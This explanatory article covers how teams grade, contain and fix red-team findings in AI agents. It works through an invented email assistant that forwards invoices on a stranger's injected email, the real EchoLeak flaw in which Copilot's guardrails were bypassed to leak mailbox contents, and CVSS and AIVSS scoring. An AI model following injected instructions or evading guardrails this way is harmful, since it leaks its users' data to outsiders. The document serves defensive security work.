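# Red-team findings and incidents in AI agents: grading severity, containing harm and tightening policy

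## Findings, incidents and how software teams respond to them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools or accounts so that it can act as well as write text. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent with the same flaw may have sent an email or deleted files before anyone looks. Companies therefore red-team their agents, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or break their rules, and collect reports of what goes wrong in ordinary use. For each problem, someone has to record what happened, decide how bad it is, keep it from spreading and change whatever allowed it.

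Software and security teams were handling findings and incidents long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In an invented example, a furniture maker gives its accounts office an email assistant, an agent that reads the office's mailbox, drafts replies, and sends and forwards messages from its own account. A tester discovers that a stranger can make the assistant forward a supplier's invoice to an address outside the firm by sending the office an email that contains instructions to the assistant. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user or operator.

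### What counts as an incident

The tester worked on a copy of the mailbox filled with made-up invoices, so no real document left the firm. Her result is a finding, which is a failure or weakness that testing has shown and that has been recorded with evidence, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is an event, in use or in testing, that caused harm or broke a boundary and needs a response. The definition includes testing because tests can go wrong. If she had connected the assistant to the live mailbox by mistake and sent a real invoice to a stranger, the firm would have had an incident even though no attacker was involved. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. For example, the firm would have a near-miss if an actual fraudster wrote to the office and the assistant tried to forward the invoice, but the mail server happened to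 reject the message because the attachment was too large.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard American reference. It is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. It takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal statute. An event is an incident if, without lawful authority, it endangers or is about to endanger the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information or systems. An actual or imminent breach of the law, or of an organization's policies on security and acceptable use, is also an incident. Because it includes imminent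 cases, this definition is broader than everyday usage. The fraudster's oversized attachment arguably qualifies, so a team that wants to count near-misses separately has to define them itself.

Google's guidance on managing security crises explains that the company typically treats a vulnerability that carries extreme risk as an incident, even when nobody is known to be exploiting it. Its examples are Heartbleed and Shellshock, two flaws in widely used software disclosed in 2014. The same people can therefore handle both findings and incidents, under the same procedure.

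### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is a grade for how bad a finding or incident is. Likelihood is the chance that the bad outcome will occur, and priority is how soon people must work on the finding or incident. Everyday speech and some scoring systems do not separate the three.

Teams usually record severity as a numbered level. In *Disaster Planning*, a chapter of Google's guidance on security and reliability, Robinson, Noonan and colleagues suggest a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is the worst. Unauthorized people on the company network might rate 0, and a temporary loss of security logs might rate 2. (Some scales run the other way. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst.) The chapter also recommends a separate scale for priority, from 0, which means responders drop everything else, to 4, which can be left for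 routine work. Severity normally stays the same once people fully understand the incident, but priority may start at 0 and fall to 1 or 2 when a critical fix is in place and only cleanup remains. According to the chapter, teams that don't share the scale can end up responding to the same incident at different speeds, because one treats it as priority 0 while another, which knows less about the circumstances, treats it as a 2.

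Likelihood matters mainly before any harm has occurred. For planning, Robinson and colleagues rank risks on a matrix of probability against impact. They advise a second look at the outliers, since an improbable event may still deserve a critical rating for its impact. Nelson and colleagues also want organizations to record a threat's potential impact and its likelihood, because risk depends on both. A finding's severity therefore describes how bad the outcome would be if someone used the weakness. Once a real invoice has gone out, nobody needs to estimate the chance of that event, but the chance of a repeat still matters.

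The severity of a flaw also depends on the system it affects. Google illustrates this with three organizations that face the same ransomware, malicious software that locks up files for payment. At the first, computers run only software that the company has signed and approved, and one engineer can deal with the alert. At the second, the attack reaches test machines that an automatic process wipes and replaces. The third has few defences and little monitoring of its systems, so the same program may cause a crisis. Similarly, the email assistant would have the same weakness whether it could send replies or only draft them, but the firm would grade the two cases very differently.

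Priority also depends on the limited number of responders. Nelson and colleagues recommend setting the speed of response by an incident's scope, likely impact and urgency, and by the resources available, rather than handling incidents in the order they arrive. They describe this judgement as perhaps the most critical decision point in the process.

### The response cycle in NIST's guide

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guidance back to a 1991 NIST publication. The first SP 800-61 followed in 2004 and its second revision in 2012. The 2012 edition showed incident response as a cycle of four phases, and many practitioners still think of it this way. An organization prepares; detects and analyses an incident; contains it, eradicates the cause and recovers; and then reviews what happened and uses the lessons to prepare for the next one.

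That circle suited 2012, when, as Nelson and colleagues recount, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. If an organization waits for a review at the end to apply lessons, it remains exposed in the meantime to a weakness it already understands. The 2025 revision therefore replaces the circle with the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the standing work of setting policy, knowing what assets and risks the organization has, and keeping safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. A category named Improvement, formally part of Identify, sits between these two layers. Lessons from every activity are collected there and passed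 back to all six Functions.

| Phase in the 2012 guide | Where the 2025 guide puts it |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

The main change is that Improvement appears in every row after the first. In the first row, it is part of Identify. A team that learns something on the second day of an incident should share it that day.

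Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before its cause is fixed. For agents, this usually means revoking credentials or halting the agent. Eradication removes the way in, such as by closing a breached account or fixing the vulnerability, and recovery restores normal service. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how long a containment measure may last. For example, an emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while some measures become permanent.

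The new edition also dropped much of the detail on how to respond, on the grounds that it changes too often and varies too much between organizations for a single static document. It describes which outcomes to aim for and leaves the procedures to other sources. Organizations can use whatever life cycle suits them, so the four phases remain a legitimate way to organize the work.

### Who responds, and what they write down

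Google's books on site reliability engineering, the company's name for the discipline of keeping large services running, supply much of the procedure. The chapters about on-call work, managing incidents, postmortems and testing come from the first edition of the main book, which is about ten years old. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten it as *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*. The chapter on incident response is in a companion volume, the *Site Reliability Workbook*.

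Engineers take turns being on call to answer alarms, and whoever is on call must be reachable and able to work on the live system within minutes. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users see directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. An on-call engineer who is stuck should soon escalate the problem, and Robinson and colleagues propose 15 minutes as a starting limit. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes one team that declares an incident if the problem needs a second team, is visible to customers, or remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis.

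After the declaration, one person becomes incident commander. This arrangement comes from the Incident Command System, which firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires. The commander keeps track of the whole incident, assigns roles and maintains a running document of the incident's state. An operations lead directs the technical work, and Google wants only that person's group to change the system. The chapter illustrates why with a story about an outage. A colleague calls in a well-meaning engineer named Malcolm, who deploys a small change without telling the person in charge of troubleshooting, and the remaining servers restart and then crash.

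Responders often have to choose between acting quickly and understanding first. The rule for outages in Google's *Incident Response* is to stop the impact and then look for the root cause. One of its cases shows the rule's value and its limit. In 2017 a faulty release of the software in Google's home speakers fetched certain files 50 times more often than expected and ran into a usage limit. Developers raised the limit and the errors stopped, but they came back as the release went out to more customers. The team relieved the symptoms three times, but could prevent a recurrence only after it had found the cause.

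Google reverses the order for suspected intrusions. Its guidance lists locking accounts and taking systems offline too early among the common mistakes, because an attacker who notices the response may hide or turn destructive. An ordinary outage carries no such risk, since a broken system "won't resist being fixed". PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, leans further towards speed. Its *Security Incident* procedure says that responders who suspect a service was the way in should disable the relevant code or shut the service down entirely. Google also allows this when the danger is imminent and clearly identifiable, so the two differ partly in emphasis, but a team still needs to know which rule it will follow before an incident begins.

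After an incident, the team writes a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work that should prevent a recurrence. Typical triggers include any data loss and any monitoring failure, which usually means that someone discovered the problem manually. In a blameless postmortem, the team looks for causes in the system and assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This practice began in healthcare and aviation. Teams avoid blame because people who expect punishment hide mistakes, and then nobody can fix the conditions that caused them. The document must still state exactly which actions led to the incident. Senior engineers then check, among other things, whether the root cause analysis went deep enough.

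The last habit is to keep regression tests, which replay old failures after each change to check that they have not returned. Google's *Testing for Reliability* compares a collection of such tests to a gallery of rogue bugs. In ordinary software, each test takes little effort to keep and shows clearly whether the bug has returned.

### The email assistant, from record to retest

The furniture maker's finding can now go through the cycle. All the figures are as invented as the firm.

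The tester's record contains the message she sent, the model version, the assistant's instructions, the tools it could use and a log of what it did. She repeated the attack 20 times, and the assistant forwarded the invoice in 6 of those attempts. Without the model version and the count, a colleague who tried the message once and saw nothing happen might close the finding as a mistake.

The on-call engineer confirms the result and grades it severity 1. An invoice reveals prices and bank details, and a sent email cannot be recalled, but the assistant cannot make payments. Likelihood is high because anyone who knows the office's email address can try. The engineer sets priority at 0 because the assistant is running in the live mailbox.

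She then searches the mail the assistant has sent since its launch for messages to unfamiliar addresses and finds none. Such a message would have turned the finding into an incident, and the firm would have had to consider notifying the supplier. She also checks whether other offices use the same assistant and finds that the sales office does. Nelson and colleagues warn against skipping this check, since a team that looks only at the known target can underestimate the problem and let it continue elsewhere.

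An administrator contains the incident in a few minutes by withdrawing both assistants' permission to send anything outside the firm. The assistants go on reading and drafting, and the clerks press "send" themselves. The engineer marks this as a temporary workaround with a two-week limit and lowers the priority to 2, but leaves the severity at 1.

The firm then has to change the agent's policy, which is the set of rules on what the agent may do. Some rules are written in the agent's instructions, while permissions and checks outside the model enforce others. Somebody proposes adding an instruction never to forward invoices to outsiders. The instruction is easy to add, but its effect depends on the same model that has just followed a stranger's text. It is also too narrow, because it doesn't cover contracts, bank statements or a reply with the invoice's contents pasted into it. The firm adds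 the instruction anyway and builds a guardrail, which is a check outside the model that can block an action or hold it for review before it takes effect. Any message to an address that is not on the approved supplier list now waits until a clerk approves it. Changing the rules and checks to block a known failure and others like it is called policy hardening. The new check can still miss a fraudster who has taken over the account of a supplier on the list, and a busy clerk may approve messages without checking them.

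With the guardrail in place, the administrator restores the sending permission on a test copy, and the tester replays her message 20 more times. The assistant still tries to forward the invoice in 5 of them, and the guardrail holds all 5. She also runs a batch of ordinary correspondence to see that legitimate mail still gets through, because annoyed users would soon switch off a check that stopped everything. The firm then restores the permission for the live assistants and stores both sets of messages as regression tests, to run again after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools. In a short postmortem, the firm traces the fault to a launch checklist that gave the assistant the same permissions as a clerk, and proposes a new checklist without naming the administrator who followed the old one.

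### Where agents strain the cycle

The story is simpler than real ones usually are, but it still involves three properties of agents that the cycle was not designed to handle.

The assistant can respond differently to the same input. It forwarded the invoice in 6 of 20 attempts, so a single replay before any repair would have had a 70 per cent chance of looking clean. If the firm had relied on the added sentence alone and then seen no forwards in 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still have been up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence and assuming independent attempts. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes roughly 300 clean attempts. The guardrail is easier to test because it is ordinary code that compares an address with a list and gives the same answer every time.

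The fault may lie in the model's training rather than in a line of code. When an engineer's change breaks a Google service, the team often reverts it. Nobody at the furniture maker can point to a line that makes the model treat a stranger's text as an instruction, because that tendency comes from training. The supplier trained the model, and its next version may reduce the tendency or bring it back in another form. Beyer and colleagues devote a chapter to major outages in conventional software that occur without a single component failing, but the analogy is only partial. Engineers can inspect how those components interact, whereas they cannot read the numbers inside a trained model as instructions.

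A faulty agent may hold valid credentials. Much security monitoring is designed to detect unauthorized access, such as through stolen passwords or unusual logins, but the assistant logged in properly and used a permission that the firm had given it. The legal definition of an incident also fits a little awkwardly, since the assistant had authority to forward mail. The firm would have to rely on the part about violating security or acceptable use policies, which helps only if it has written a policy that covers the case. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out Google's own rules for agents that work on its live systems. Each agent has an identity separate from any human's and receives access only on demand, without standing credentials like those of its developers, and people must be able to interrupt whatever it does. The paper's account of these design rules does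 not measure how well they hold, but they make an agent's actions easier to tell apart from a person's and its access easier to cut. At the furniture maker, cutting all of the assistant's access would have stopped the leak at once, but it would also have stopped the office's replies to its suppliers.

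## EchoLeak: a finding in Microsoft 365 Copilot from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product that closely resembles the furniture maker's email assistant. It works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and documents the employee can open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the startup Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot leak what it had found. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. Its identifier is CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws.

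EchoLeak counts as a finding because the only leak on record is the researchers' own demonstration, on a deployed product with its normal safeguards. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence of attacks on customers. It calls the exploit the first known prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", which could be misread as describing a criminal attack.

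### What could leak, and why nobody had to click

According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack could extract anything in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to write an answer. This included the chat history, the names of the user and the organization, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files and Teams conversations.

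One of Copilot's ordinary searches could retrieve the outsider's email, and the model then treated the email's text as instructions. Copilot could not send mail itself, but the program that displayed its answers automatically contacted certain web addresses, so displaying an answer could be enough to send data out in one of those requests. Microsoft had several guardrails, including a filter for injected instructions and another for outgoing links, but Aim found a way past each.

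Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", although the victim still had to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who occasionally asks it for something like a summary of recent emails. Because the victim did nothing unusual or careless, training employees to avoid suspicious links would not have helped.

### Five months from report to disclosure

Aim's team spent about three months learning how Copilot works internally, according to Aim cofounder Adir Gruss in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The team reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center in January. Microsoft attempted a repair in April, found related problems in May, and completed the repair that month. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025. Gruss called the five-month timeline "on the (very) high side" and attributed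 the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft tells customers that they don't need to do anything and that it published the entry for transparency. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence and has a dash where the affected version would normally go. Someone repeating the test later could not learn from it which model or instructions Copilot was using.

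The advisory also states that nobody had exploited the flaw, and a Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with it before it affected customers. Ravia knew of no affected customers either, but he cites Microsoft's confirmation, so his statement is not independent evidence. None of these statements explains how Microsoft looked for victims. The attack could also stop Copilot from mentioning the malicious email, so a victim would have had little reason to complain. The claim that no customer was harmed is plausible, but it rests mainly on Microsoft's word.

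Containment was weaker than at the furniture maker, where an administrator cut off the risky permission within minutes. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that could have blocked EchoLeak. From January until at least the April repair, customers' main protection was that Aim told nobody but Microsoft, and Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished. Publishing earlier would have warned customers, but it would also have given attackers the method while customers had no defence.

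Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options restore a boundary, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. Gruss thinks the basic fault is that the model handles trusted and untrusted text in the same process, and neither change fixes that. He expects a lasting repair to require either a new design that separates the two or mandatory guardrails around every agent. Aim sells such guardrails, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, though the need for a second repair in May is some evidence for it.

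Microsoft has since disclosed similar flaws in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists one that also let an outsider extract information through injected commands, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another from June 2026. The public descriptions are too short to show whether these are variants of EchoLeak or separate flaws.

Other companies' agents had the same kind of weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out the contents of a connected Gmail inbox. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no known victims. The data would have left OpenAI's servers directly, so a victim's employer might have found no trace in its own logs. Customers therefore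 depend on the provider to detect attacks as well as fix the flaw.

### How eight answers become a score of 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. In CVSS version 3.1, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical. The scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a base score. The scorer also publishes the answers in a short code called a vector, so that other people can check them.

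In Microsoft's CVSS vector for EchoLeak, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N describes how easy the attack is, and S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N describes how far the harm reaches and how bad it is.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds its own analysis to many CVE entries. It scored EchoLeak at only 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains both sets of answers. The numbers in brackets below are the weights CVSS gives each answer.

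| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
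| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches resources under a different security authority | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information escapes | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None (0) | None (0) |

The top four answers measure how easy the attack is. The formula multiplies their weights by a constant:

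Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

This is the highest value possible, since no answer could make the attack easier. The bottom three answers measure the harm, and the formula combines them so that the total always stays below 1:

Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Scope has no weight of its own, but it determines which version of the remaining formula applies. For a changed scope, the calculation is:

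Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

Base score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

With NVD's answers, the combined harm is 0.56. The scope is unchanged, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

The Critical label depends on both disputed answers. If Microsoft had changed only one of them, the rating would have dropped to High, with a score of 8.2 for a change to Scope or 8.6 for a change to Integrity.

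The full vector continues with E:U/RL:O/RC:C, which means that exploit code was unproven, an official fix existed and the report was confirmed. These entries lower the score as circumstances change. STAR Labs (2025) gives an adjusted score of 8.1 for another Microsoft flaw with the same vector. "Unproven" seems inconsistent with Aim's working demonstration, although Aim had kept it private until the day of the advisory. News reports generally quoted the unadjusted score of 9.3.

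### Why the American database scored it lower

NVD added its CVSS vector on 10 July 2025, according to the change history at CVEFeed (2025). It gave its reasons that October in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025). The analyst found "No identification of security boundaries being crossed" for Scope and no impact on Integrity.

Part of the gap probably comes from how little Microsoft published. Its one-sentence description doesn't mention an outside email or the mailboxes and files within reach. Aim had already published a much fuller account, but the CVE entry did not link to it until 4 August, after NVD's analysis. An analyst who relied on the entry could reasonably have concluded that nobody had identified a boundary.

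Even with more detail, the rating for Scope in CVSS would have been open to dispute. Scope records whether harm crosses from one security authority to another. Copilot was reading files that the employee had every right to open, through access that the employer had granted, so on one reading everything happened within one authority. Aim argues that a message from outside the organization should never have been able to direct the use of data from inside it. It calls this an "LLM scope violation", which is a different idea from Scope in CVSS. Microsoft's Scope rating fits Aim's view better, but Microsoft does not explain the choice in its advisory.

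The integrity rating is no clearer. Ravia claims a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, while Microsoft rated the impact Low and NVD rated it None. NVD is right if only stored files count as data, because the attack altered none of them, but the attacker did alter data if Copilot's answers also count.

NVD and Microsoft also disagree in this way about flaws outside AI. NVD's October report compares their answers for 40 Microsoft flaws, or 320 answers in total, and they agree on 267 (83.4 per cent). Microsoft marked Scope as Changed for 12 of the 40 flaws, and NVD disagreed on 9 of those. The EchoLeak dispute was therefore typical of these two scorers and is not evidence that NVD takes AI flaws less seriously.

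### Microsoft's own classes for AI flaws

Microsoft also grades flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low to decide what to handle first. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced separate rules for AI. The current version of these rules divides security flaws into two categories. "Inference manipulation" covers inputs, including prompt injection, that change a model's response without changing the model. "Inferential information disclosure" covers secrets that someone can work out by questioning a model, such as its training data, other users' inputs or its design.

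Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click at least once. For inferential disclosure, the grade depends on how confidential the information is. Copying a confidential model is Critical, while reconstructing confidential training records or extracting another user's confidential inputs is Important. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

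Microsoft does not regard extracting a service's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, as a vulnerability, so it gives this no severity grade. It treats harmful content, such as hate speech or help with weapons, as either in or out of scope for investigation, but does not grade its severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed grading some of these findings in June 2026, with a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The scale is modelled on CVSS, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft it.

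EchoLeak is plainly Critical under Microsoft's rules, and the arguments about Scope and Integrity don't change that. The Copilot flaw that STAR Labs lists from 2026 required action by a user, and Microsoft rated it Important, with a CVSS score of 7.1. Microsoft's severity classes are easier to apply than a CVSS vector because the rater has fewer questions to answer, but they are also coarser. An injection that steals one unimportant email and one that empties a bank account could both be Critical. If an agent deletes its user's files by mistake, with no attacker involved, the incident doesn't fit the definition of prompt injection.

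### What bug bounties reward

During a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bug bounty for Copilot, an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It paid only for flaws that it rated Critical or Important, and the reward also depended on the type of flaw. An excellent report of Critical inference manipulation could earn $8,000, while an excellent report of Critical code injection, in which the attacker's own program runs on the target, could earn $30,000.

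Microsoft normally pays no bounty for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, for extracted system prompts, or for responses in which a model only simulates running code. It also excludes weaknesses in agents that customers have designed insecurely, and types of flaw that it is already working to fix broadly. The last exclusion keeps Microsoft from paying repeatedly for one known problem, but gives researchers less reason to look for new versions of it.

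Google sorts reports to its AI bounty program by what the attacker achieves and how important the product is. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for attacks that extract sensitive data. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, Google calls the first kind "rogue actions", and bonuses can raise the payment to $30,000. Google therefore offers more for attacks that change accounts or data than for attacks that extract data, whereas Microsoft's severity rules treat the two alike.

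The companies also seem to differ on stolen models. Microsoft rates the copying of a confidential model as Critical, while Google pays at most $5,000 for model theft. This comparison is rough, because bounties reflect a company's budget and the kinds of report it wants as well as severity. The two are closer on harmful content. Google's bounty does not cover it, and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that Google asks people to report it through the product instead.

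### How consistently people assign scores

According to the CVSS documentation, a score should not depend on who assigns it. Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. After discussing likely trouble spots with three experienced evaluators, they surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally. The participants scored common types of flaw, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people visit. Their answers on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope were inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed their severity rating.

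The study covered conventional flaws that professionals routinely encounter and did not include agents. An assessment took about five minutes on average. Still, agents make two of the three unreliable metrics, Scope and User Interaction, harder to judge. Scope was disputed for EchoLeak. Microsoft and NVD both scored User Interaction as None, but a strict scorer could object that the victim had to ask Copilot a question. Scoring it as Required would by itself have lowered Microsoft's 9.3 to 8.2.

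Attack Complexity is also hard to score when an attack works only some of the time, as it did in 6 of 20 attempts at the furniture maker. A scorer might choose Low, because anyone can send an email, or High, because the attacker cannot control the model's response. With NVD's other values for EchoLeak, Low gives a score of 7.5 and High gives 5.9, which is Medium severity. Low is the better choice here because an attacker can keep sending emails. If each email works 30 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97 per cent.

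A team that grades agent findings should therefore record the vector, a sentence of reasoning for each disputed answer, and the number of attempts and successes, which CVSS has no field for. It should be especially careful with a rule such as "repair anything above 9 within a day", which would have made EchoLeak an emergency for a team using Microsoft's score but routine work for one using NVD's. The base score also leaves out how much an agent can do without asking anyone, which AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, adds to the calculation.

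## AIVSS: a severity score for weaknesses in agents

AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, is a project of OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The method starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

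OWASP argues that CVSS suits software whose permissions put a fixed limit on the damage a flaw can cause. An agent can plan, use tools and remember, so the same flaw may cause much more damage. The document's example is SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database, with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what the contents mean and email them to a competitor. OWASP thinks this should raise the rating from High to Critical.

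CVSS accounts for more of this than the example suggests. Version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, has separate ratings for harm to systems beyond the one with the flaw, which replaced Scope, the metric Microsoft and NVD disagreed on when scoring EchoLeak. (Both used version 3.1, so neither of their scores can go into AIVSS.) OWASP tells scorers to count every system the agent can reach through its tools, so a well-connected agent already gets a higher CVSS score, and AIVSS then adds more points for the same connections. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, access to internal development tools helps raise the CVSS score to 9.4 and also earns the highest AIVSS rating for tools. The argument for AIVSS is stronger for properties that CVSS has no field for, such as acting without approval or remembering things between sessions.

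### Ten factors and a formula

For each flaw, the scorer rates ten properties of the agent as absent (0.0), partial (0.5) or full (1.0).

| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly restricted | Broad and powerful access |
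| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for search and questions | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same behaviour | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
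| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as one role per tool | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

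Two equations turn these ratings into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score, raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of one. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default, reasoning that many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse, and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

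The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective safeguards, 0.83 for incomplete or untested ones, and 0.67 for safeguards that the organization has validated and can enforce consistently. The default is 1.00. The scorer rounds only the final result, to the nearest tenth, with halves rounded up. The severity bands match those of CVSS, with Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

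The mitigation factor also multiplies the CVSS part, so the result can fall below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP says it settled on the 0.67 factor by consensus and expects to adjust it when organizations report how well their safeguards work.

### The same flaw in two agents

Suppose the furniture maker keeps records on its suppliers, and an employee with permission to edit them hides instructions in one entry. OWASP gives a CVSS score of 5.8 to a similar flaw, in which an insider poisons the documents that a public relations agent consults. Two of the firm's agents read the supplier records. One answers clerks' questions and can't change anything. The other can run code and pays suppliers without waiting for approval. It also remembers suppliers between sessions and uses separate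 accounts for email and the bank.

| Factor | Read-only assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Context | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Identity | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Sum** | **2.5** | **7.5** |

With the default multipliers, the scores are:

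Read-only assistant: 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 6.82, which rounds to 6.8 (Medium)

Payments agent: 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 (High)

Using 5.8 for both isolates the effect of the ten factors. A real scorer would probably give the payments agent a higher CVSS score as well, because the flaw could also affect the firm's bank account.

The rating for non-determinism is uncertain. The payments agent's behaviour varies, as it does for most agents built on language models, so the choice between 0.5 and 1.0 depends on whether the scorer considers the agent's guardrails "strict" or "weak". A rating of 1.0 raises the sum to 8.0 and the score by only 0.2, to 9.1, but that is enough to make the flaw Critical.

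Safeguards can move the score much further. Suppose the firm now makes a clerk approve every payment and every piece of code. If the scorer treats this as a loss of autonomy and changes the autonomy rating to 0.0, the score falls from 8.9 to 8.4. If the scorer treats it as a strong mitigation, the score falls to 5.9, which is Medium. The formula doesn't determine which is right, so two careful scorers could differ by 2.5 points on the same safeguard.

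### What changed from the 2025 version

Version 0.5, which OWASP published in 2025, took an average:

AIVSS = (CVSS + sum of factors) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

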